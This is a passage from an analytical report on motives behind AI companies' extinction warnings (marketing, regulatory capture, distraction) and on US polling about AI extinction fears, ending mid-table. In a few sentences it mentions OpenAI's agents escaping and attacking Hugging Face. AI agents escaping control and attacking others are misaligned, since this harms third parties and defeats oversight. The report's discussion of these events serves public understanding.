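A better defence is that some founders voiced the fear before they had AI companies to promote. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But OpenAI began as an organisation for making AI safe, so the fear soon helped it raise money and recruit staff, and he may have foreseen that. His later statements also weaken the defence. As OpenAI grew, he talked less about extinction,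 and in late 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to die. Either his opinion had changed or he had found that fear no longer helped the business.

Most of the big technology companies played down fears of AI, which one would not expect if fear sold AI well. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg had invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he worried that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as harmful. Both men evidently thought fear was bad for business. Their example is not decisive, because a company with an established product needs dramatic claims less than a start-up that must raise billions based on what it might build.

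Coxon's testimony is harder to reconcile with the marketing theory. A company that uses fear as advertising should sound more frightened in public than in private, and he reported the opposite. Only people inside the companies can confirm his account, but several of them supported it under their own names.

The evidence shows that warnings of extinction do little harm to an AI company's appeal to investors and may improve it, but not that executives give the warnings for that reason. Commercial pressure could shape the warnings without anyone lying, because investors give the most money to founders who expect AI to transform the world, and people who expect that are also more likely to expect catastrophe. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the constant claim that human-level AI is months away as central to the pitch for investment,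 and founders who sincerely believe that claim pitch it better than those who are pretending.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was President Trump's chief AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Both men have interests of their own, though these don't prove them wrong any more than Anthropic's interests prove it wrong. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away and had much to lose from rules on open models.

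The theory behind the accusation is sound. A large company might welcome a law that cost it money if the law hurt its future rivals more. Suppose a new law required every AI developer to spend $50 million a year on audits and paperwork. Anthropic, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, could easily afford this. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to close or sell itself.

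In October, Sacks attacked a safety bill circulating in Congress that he described as written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that Sacks argued this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A rough estimate suggests he has a point. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need 25 billion seconds, or about 7 million hours, to reach that threshold. If renting the chip cost $2 an hour, training the model would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the cost would fall every year as chips became cheaper.

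That is an argument about where to set the limit. Sacks acknowledged that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier. The limit may also reflect habit more than strategy, because the European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify the most powerful models. The accusation would look much stronger if Anthropic resisted a higher limit that still covered itself and its main rivals.

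Amodei's November proposals fit the accusation less well. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside companies, as well as the government's power to block training and the wait of 60 to 90 days. Assessments and audits are the kind of fixed cost that favours large companies. But the waiting period would mostly affect the company with the strongest model, and a company using weaker models could catch up during each wait. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks nevertheless called the plan regulatory capture. It also reports that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Agreement among the leading companies can make the accusation more plausible, since they would share a protected market, but it also makes it unlikely that the plan is a trick by Anthropic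 to hurt OpenAI.

The rules that companies opposed are as informative about their motives as the rules they requested. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta fought a California bill, SB 1047, which would have placed binding safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. The bill largely spared small companies, so a company that wanted to burden them had little reason to support it, while one that sincerely wanted binding rules against catastrophe had good reason to, even with reservations about the details. OpenAI's opposition therefore counts against the idea that it was seeking regulatory capture, at least then, but also against its stated wish for regulation. Anthropic's refusal to join the rest of the industry in defending open models in July 2026 could reflect either commercial interest or concern about safety, because open models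 compete with the ones Anthropic sells and are also what someone afraid of misuse would most want to restrict.

In September, as an alternative, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves. He argued that because they were the companies at the frontier, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to. He rejected their request for an exemption from antitrust law, which he thought would let them "form a cartel", and argued that product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, already disciplined them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that the European Union had chosen a similar course and would apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

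Companies that followed Sacks's advice might need the antitrust exemption he refused them, because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Liability is also poorly suited to preventing extinction, since a court can't take more from a company than the company is worth, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability could still discourage smaller accidents, such as the summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

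He also doubted the independence of METR, a non-profit that tests Anthropic's models. METR has since reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding the company was unlikely to want publicized.

Whatever its intentions, Anthropic had achieved little regulatory capture by December 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had reported that lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI leaders as a political liability and wished they would be quiet. This doesn't clear Anthropic's motives, since it may have tried and failed. But it suggests that warnings of extinction are a poor method of capture, because they alarmed officials without making them more willing to adopt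 Anthropic's rules.

Some critics who share Sacks's suspicion want more regulation. Newport would make the government's voluntary programme for testing new models compulsory, to check the claims of any company that boasts of its product's destructive power. Karpf blames the race on a handful of companies operating without restraint, and objects to Amodei's plan on the grounds that the industry should not police itself. Suspicion of the companies' motives is a good argument against letting them write the rules, but a weak one against regulating them, because outside tests would expose exaggerated claims and would be needed by everyone if the claims were true.

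### Distraction

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says the real danger is "in the present", in job losses, wider surveillance and the concentration of power. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, criticised the 2023 statement. The institute wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The distraction claim is about both public concern and how institutions use their time. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, and an agency can hire only so many inspectors. If a committee spends the spring on runaway superintelligence, it may never get to software that wrongly rejects people for jobs or benefits, even if voters remain as worried about jobs and benefits as before. Experiments can test whether a warning shifts an individual's concerns, but not whether it changes what a committee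 works on.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has made the institutional case in most detail. His *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) begins with the American tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies found a new way to achieve the same end, by directing attention to harm that has not happened yet. An American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement published that May, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.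 She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

This is good evidence that the statement quickly changed how a powerful official talked, but there is less evidence that it displaced attention to present harms. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has rules on present-day uses such as hiring and policing as well as extra duties for the most powerful models, so worry about those models had added to the law. Von der Leyen could have wanted to weaken it later for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind America and China. Kayser-Bril offers examples instead of a count. A stronger test would compare the number of hearings, bills and inspectors devoted to present harms before and after May 2023.

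He observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. But he doesn't explain why no earlier industry discovered that loudly predicting disaster protects a company from regulation, if it does. He doubts that the executives planned the strategy together, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Dan Hendrycks's answer in 2023, that people should attend to both kinds of harm, is correct but doesn't address the shortage of time and staff. American politics in 2026 provides a better answer. Fear of extinction received more attention that autumn than ever before, and in the same months candidates who campaigned against data centres won enough seats to help take control of Congress. The two concerns seem to have grown together, perhaps because both reflect distrust of the same companies. Attention to extinction therefore doesn't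 simply replace attention to everything else. But lawmakers who want to do something about AI may still write rules for catastrophes and think the job done, even though checking whether a model can help to make a pathogen won't reveal whether it discriminates against job applicants.

### Sincere but mistaken, or sincere but empty

Some critics accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere. In 2023 Rushkoff thought most signatories were, and Nathan Lambert thinks Anthropic's staff are, though he considers their judgement distorted. Even Sacks has moved partly toward this view. In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). People who panic believe in the danger, so this is a different complaint from fear-mongering, which is deliberate. He may think a few cynics started the panic and many others came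 to believe in the danger.

Proving that the executives are honest about their feelings would not answer critics of this kind, because the disagreement is about the technology.

Campaigners who want AI development to stop share the fear but think the companies' promises are worthless. The Stop AI movement dismissed the June pledges as empty words. The New Republic judged Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, reasonable but far too modest for someone who expects civilisation to be in danger within a year or two. It argued that a company that stopped would lose its staff and investors to others, so it did not consider him simply a hypocrite. Like Luria, who was looking for reasons to sell shares, the campaigners would believe in a slowdown when the companies stopped training models.

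Amodei answered with a comparison to driving on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He told CNBC that AI that helps build AI is like a machine that lets someone who used to drive at 60 miles an hour drive at 200, and that Anthropic had decided to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain for safety. In this comparison, Anthropic is still moving 50% faster than before.

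## How many people are worried: polls and their wording

In September 2026 most American adults told pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, or saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But figures from polls on the subject since 2023 have ranged from 4% to 78%, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

### The polls of September 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The widely quoted headline figure of 73% combines these two groups. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

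Most of those people may not have been picturing a machine takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but harming people is much less extreme than killing everyone.

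Politico commissioned the other widely quoted poll. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. News reports gave the result as 63%, "about two-thirds" or 78%. The full breakdown of answers explains most of the discrepancy.

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of adults |
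|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Small | 15% |
| None | 7% |
| Gave no answer | 15% |

The top three answers add up to 63%, the figure in Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded this up to two-thirds. Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, reached 78% by including people who saw a small risk. Only Anadolu Agency's Turkish version conflicts with the other reports. It put the share who called the risk moderate at a third, which would raise the total to 70%. That looks like a mistake, because Sputnik gave 46% for "significant" and "moderate" together, which fits a "moderate" share of 26%, not 33%.

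An editor could therefore have accurately reported 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% from the same poll. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) makes a stronger claim than any of these figures supports. Public First asked people to judge a risk, and someone can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified of it. Respondents also meant different things by "moderate", which could be one chance in a hundred to one person and one in three to another.

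### One question since 2023

The best way to see whether concern has grown is to compare answers to the same question over time. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In the first result, from 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023).

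People on social media and in the press objected to how YouGov had reached that number. Respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about pausing AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". These could have put them in a gloomy mood, so YouGov removed or moved the earlier questions in a second poll a few days later. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and anyone who answered "impossible" skipped the question about concern. It also placed AI in a list with eight other possible causes of extinction, including nuclear weapons and an alien invasion. The result was again 46%.

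| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |

The November 2023 reading, also from YouGov, came six months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. If the statement raised public concern, the increase had disappeared by then. The share who were "not at all concerned" had grown from 17% to 23%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the reading for late 2024, which was seven points lower than the year before, a drop too large to be sampling error. Over 20 months in which AI models improved greatly and their makers kept warning about them, concern about extinction fell by about a fifth. Perhaps the shock of ChatGPT wore off as people got used to it and nothing terrible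 happened.

By 2026 concern was rising again, at least among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about three in ten Americans, their increase alone would raise the national figure by nearly six points.

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of 2,177 adult citizens were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This result isn't comparable with the other readings because some of the 41% may have been thinking of another technology, such as nuclear weapons, rather than AI.

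### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, conservatives were if anything slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. Three years later, the share who were worried was 17 points higher among liberals than among conservatives. The conservative share had hardly changed, though, and at 44% it was still large, so the fear is not confined to one side.

The change of president is an obvious explanation. Donald Trump, who took office in January 2025, has promoted the AI industry and played down the danger. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which describes a survey of 5,154 adults, reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while confidence overall had barely changed. People seem to have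 been responding to who was in power, since a change in the technology itself is unlikely to have made Democrats trust it less and Republicans trust it more by almost the same amount.

Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the extinction figures, though. If it did, conservatives should have become less worried as liberals became more so, but liberals' worry rose sharply while conservatives' didn't change. The events of 2025 and 2026 may have made everyone more uneasy, with loyalty to Trump cancelling this out among conservatives. That would explain the difference, though the polls can't confirm it.

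The split existed before Coxon resigned. The Rutgers survey ended in August, and in YouGov's poll about "a technology" the previous winter, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. The gap between parties isn't strictly comparable with the one between liberals and conservatives, but both are in the same direction.

The gap between the parties looks wider or narrower depending on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, as did 60% of Trump voters, and the 17% who thought destruction almost certain were evenly divided between the two groups. A few days later, a poll for The Economist, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found a much bigger gap, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious,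 against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. "The risks of AI" covers jobs, surveillance and the power of technology companies, on which the parties already have established positions. Extinction is a newer political issue, and many Republicans who reject the rest of the case against AI evidently still find it plausible.

A study by Clearer Thinking used regression, a statistical method that estimates how well several traits together predict an outcome, and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. But the study combined 16 different worries, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems, into one score, and such an average could easily hide a split over extinction.

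### How the wording changes the answer

Several pollsters asked about AI and extinction within two weeks of one another in April 2023. Public opinion can't have changed much between polls, so the differences in their results are a fair guide to how wording, scales and samples affect the answers. Besides YouGov, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults on 14 April and adjusted the results to match the American population. The table lists these two polls with later ones, from the highest figure to the lowest.

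| What people said | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, no date given | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
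| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, June 2026 | 27% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| The same, within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

The largest percentages come from questions about what AI could do. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 76% thought that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should say yes, as should someone who puts it at 90%, so "could" questions mostly separate people who rule out the danger from people who don't.

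The numbers are lower when pollsters ask what is likely. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 25% in the title are those who also left AI off their list of important issues. The title understates the finding by replacing "likely" with "could". Far more than a quarter of voters would probably have agreed if asked whether AI could end humanity.

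**Deadlines.** Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years and within 50 years. The share who thought it at least moderately likely was 9% for ten years and 22% for 50. YouGov set no deadline in its poll that month, and 44% said extinction was "at least somewhat likely". The two polls also used different answer scales, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap. But someone who expects AI to cause extinction more than 50 years from now would be counted in YouGov's 44% and not in either Rethink Priorities figure. Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade, so a poll with no time limit can't show how many people agree with him.

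**Rankings.** When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause of extinction, only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four specific threats listed. With this wording, someone who fears AI almost as much as nuclear war counts only towards nuclear war. When YouGov let people rate each threat separately that same month, AI came fifth of nine. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about world war, while 53% were concerned about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Climate change had fallen from about half of respondents to a third. Two years had passed, but much of the drop must come from the limit of three choices.

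Asking people to rank dangers is the better way to learn how they compare them, while asking them to rate each danger separately is the better way to learn how many people worry about it at all. Campaigners who cite the ratings and sceptics who cite the rankings can therefore both be right about the same public.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in 2025. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who trusts that the safeguards will exist can agree with this statement without being worried.

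The clearest effect comes from offering a middle option, and it appears in two polls about AI in general, taken within days of each other in spring 2026. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said more harm, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported on 30 March. From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens what effect AI would have on their own lives, and only 28% expected a negative one. But YouGov let them say "neither positive nor negative", which 28% did, and another 12% were not sure. Many of Quinnipiac's 55% probably had no strong view and leaned towards harm when they had to choose.

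### What "concerned about the possibility" means

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is useful because its wording has stayed the same. But a "yes" is hard to interpret, because a person can be very concerned about an outcome and still think it unlikely.

People can also think an outcome likely without worrying about it. In YouGov's second poll in April 2023, 62% of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers presumably see the end of the world as part of a divine plan and so don't dread it. For AI the two figures were almost the same, 44% and 46%, though the people who thought extinction likely were not necessarily the same people who were concerned.

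"Concerned" is also a mild word. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, where people could choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". If the same holds for extinction, a headline that turns concern into fear may double the apparent number of frightened people, which is a reason to look at the "very concerned" separately. They were 19% of adults in YouGov's April 2023 poll and 38% in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, but the questions were worded differently, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase is real.

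Members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI themselves, discussed YouGov's wording in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. One commenter thought the concern question would probably bias the results. The phrase "the possibility that AI will" assumes that AI could end the human race, and respondents who have never considered the idea may infer that experts believe it. This seems to matter little, because the second poll of April 2023 let people call it impossible first, and although 10% did, the total share who were concerned did not change.

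In the same poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race is worried about the human race ending. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than the general event that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something to imagine, so at least some of the concern that pollsters record about AI and extinction must arise when the pollster brings it up.

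YouGov worded its question differently in Britain on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's post. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording removes the ambiguity about feelings and offers both answers on equal terms. It doesn't specify a probability, so one person could consider a 5% chance of everyone dying realistic while another considers it unrealistic.

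### Agreement, uncertainty and online panels

Some people tend to say yes to any question out of politeness, haste or boredom, which survey researchers call agreement bias. It is worst when respondents are asked to agree or disagree with a statement. The 2023 poll in which 70% of voters endorsed the one-sentence statement on extinction used this format. A scale from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned" reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

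YouGov's list of nine threats offers a rough check on how much careless agreement inflates the result. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and 10% were concerned about all nine threats. Some of that 10% may be anxious people who meant every answer. But even if all of them clicked "concerned" without reading, removing them would leave 36% of the sample worried about AI, so careless agreement can't have produced most of the result.

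"Not sure" answers make a larger difference than they seem to. In YouGov's first poll 13% of people were unsure, so the 46% who were concerned about AI made up 53% of those with an opinion. A pollster that offered no "not sure" option might have reported that most Americans were worried. Leaving out people who gave no answer also brings the two big polls of September 2026 closer together. In Public First's poll for Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 15% gave no answer. In Quinnipiac's, 73% were concerned and only about 2% gave the interviewers no answer. Among those who did answer, the figure was 74% in both polls. The exact match is a coincidence, since the questions differ, but undecided people may be the main reason for the gap between 63% and 73%.

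People who have worked in technology seem no more worried than others, but fewer of them are undecided. In YouGov's poll about "a technology" ending the human race, 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry were concerned and 51% were not, leaving 6% unsure. Among all Americans, 41% were concerned, 45% were not and 14% were unsure.

Most of these polls use online panels of people who have volunteered to take surveys, often for small rewards. YouGov selects panel members who resemble a random sample of the population, then weights their answers by age, education, past vote and other traits. This works well when those are the traits that matter. YouGov did not adjust for AI use, which could also matter. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Suppose that frequent users made up 30% of a panel but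 only 20% of the public, and that people who never used AI were underrepresented by the same 10 points. The poll would then overstate national concern by 2.6 points. The 2.2-point margin of error that Public First gives for the Politico poll doesn't include this kind of error, because it covers only random sampling error.

Researchers can avoid some of this by inviting people chosen at random, for instance from a list of addresses, to join a panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses such a panel, with about 1,300 people in each of two rounds, in February and March and in June and July. This method is slower and more expensive, so polls that appear within days of a news story nearly always rely on volunteers.

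A preamble such as "AI researchers recently warned that..." could raise concern by reminding people of the warning or hinting at the expected answer. The one direct test here found no clear effect. In April 2023 YouGov gave three random groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. One group read no introduction, another read about technology leaders who feared "profound risks", and the third read those fears together with the critics' reply. Support for a pause was 57%, 61% and 60%, differences that chance could explain. The introduction about technology leaders' fears had produced 69% support in YouGov's first poll only days earlier, so question order, the sample or the fading of the news apparently mattered more than the preamble.

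In mid-September 2026, though, a pollster hardly needed a preamble, because AI and extinction had just led the news for a week. The answers people gave Public First may accurately reflect what they thought that day, but they may not predict well what the same people will think by Christmas.

### Age, sex and use of AI

Young Americans worry much more than old ones about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. The poll of 1,000 people included only about 200 in each of those groups, so each figure could easily be off by seven points, but a 30-point gap is far too large to be chance. YouGov's first poll, with 20 times as many people, also showed a strong age effect.

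Much of this age gap has little to do with AI. Young people were also about twice as likely as older people to worry about the human race ending from any cause (62% to 29%), and the gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids and aliens as for AI. There was no gap for nuclear weapons and world war, which older people grew up fearing. Three in ten young people thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of the over-65s.

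The difference between users and non-users of AI is nearly as large. Frequent users are more worried, so the fear is not limited to people who don't know the technology. The two groups gave almost identical answers about nuclear weapons, 70% and 69%, so frequent users are not simply more anxious about everything. In the survey of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. More recently, Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about AI, though the question was about AI in general rather than extinction.

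These findings don't show that using AI makes people afraid. Young people use it more, and in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT launched, frequent users were enthusiasts who also read more about AI, including the warnings. By spring 2026, only 26% of Americans told YouGov that they never used AI tools. Users had become a much more ordinary group, and the earlier gap in fear between frequent users and other people may have shrunk or closed.

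Sex seems to matter less. In Clearer Thinking's analysis, only two traits noticeably predicted concern about AI, being a woman and being spiritual, and both effects were very modest. All the demographic traits together explained 8% of the variation between people. The analysis covered concern about AI in general, so it doesn't show that women fear extinction more. YouGov found that men use AI more than women for many purposes. In June 2025, 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help write computer code. If people who use AI more also worry about it more, a simple comparison of the sexes could hide any extra worry among women.

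### Did the September warnings change opinion?

The Argument's 27% from June counts people who think extinction is likely, while Politico's 63% from September includes everyone who sees a moderate risk that it could happen, so comparing them doesn't show whether Coxon and Amodei increased the number of believers. To detect a change, the same pollster has to ask the same question before and after.

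Two American pollsters did that, but with questions about AI's effects in general. Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 39% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But if each poll questioned about 1,000 people, chance could produce a difference of up to four points, so the true change might have been between a fall of one point and a rise of seven.

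Quinnipiac recorded no rise. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and at the end of September 53% did. That share had risen 11 points in the year before March. Opinion of AI had been getting worse long before the most widely seen warning in the industry's history, but on this measure it stopped getting worse at some point in the six months when the warning came out.

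The comparison could miss changes in opinion. Over six months, opinion could have improved during the summer and then dropped back in September. A person can also become more afraid of extinction while still expecting AI to be useful at work, and neither question would detect that change. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in the week of the warnings, but this was also about AI's impact in general.

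YouGov's question about the human race is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of views on extinction, but its baseline is from 2023. The 19-point rise among liberals since then took place over a period that included a change of president, a long campaign against data centres and the escape of OpenAI's agents. Some of the rise may well be due to the events of September, but there is no way to tell how much. The differences between the parties over the previous winter and summer suggest that a good part of it came earlier.

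These polls make it unlikely that the warnings turned large numbers of Americans against AI within three weeks. They don't show whether the warnings made people more afraid of extinction. Even a sudden jump in the polls would have been hard to attribute to Coxon, because Amodei's call for a slowdown and new details about the runaway agents reached the same people in the same few days, and there was no comparison group that hadn't heard them.

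## What the concern leads to: priorities, trust, policy and action

Few Americans rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, even if they think it likely to cause human extinction. Jain reported that 27% of voters in The Argument's June 2026 poll thought extinction from AI was likely. Nearly all of them (25% of all voters) left AI off their top two issues. Only 6% of all voters included AI in their top two.

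Subtracting the 25% from the 27% leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. People who said that AI would probably kill everyone therefore seem to have been only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a priority, though the published figures are rounded and the true gap could be wider. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, so they must have had other concerns, such as jobs.

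### Why people rank extinction so low

Jain's explanation is that voters may find a danger worrying in the abstract, but it stays theoretical until they see it affect their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 gave little hint of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans.

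The comparison is limited because nobody could change their vote after an extinction. A smaller accident would have to convince people of the danger first, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would do it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have been such an accident, but few ordinary people had noticed it by late summer. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants in the research firm's August focus groups on AI had never heard of the attack.

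People also distance themselves from other AI risks. In a survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, but only 41% of workers in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. Workers can reasonably expect to keep their jobs while others lose theirs, but nobody can expect to be spared in a human extinction, so people who feel distant from that risk must either think it is far off or not have fully taken it in.

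Another explanation is that people who feel helpless have little reason to make extinction a voting issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

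Voters also had trouble telling the parties apart on AI. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Even a voter who strongly fears extinction can't choose between two candidates on that basis if both seem equally unlikely to prevent it.

One explanation is that many people who call extinction likely don't firmly believe it. They find it plausible enough to pick "likely" in a poll, then think no more about it. The Argument's poll results partly support this. If even a fifth of the 27% who expected extinction had been certain of it, expected it soon and thought politicians could stop it, they would have made up more than 5% of voters, and nearly all of them would probably have ranked AI highly. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. Few voters, therefore, combine an urgent belief in extinction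 with hope that politicians can prevent it, though the poll can't show which of the two is usually missing.

### Whether AI became a bigger issue after September

In late 2025, AI was too minor an issue for some pollsters to offer it as an answer. Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 15 that did not include AI. By the following summer, the list had 16 issues, including AI. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue, and 2% did in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), which used the same question. In both polls, 4% put it first or second.

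Two polls from October, after the resignation of Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, appear in Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

| Poll | Date in 2026 | What voters had to name | Named AI |
|---|---|---|---|
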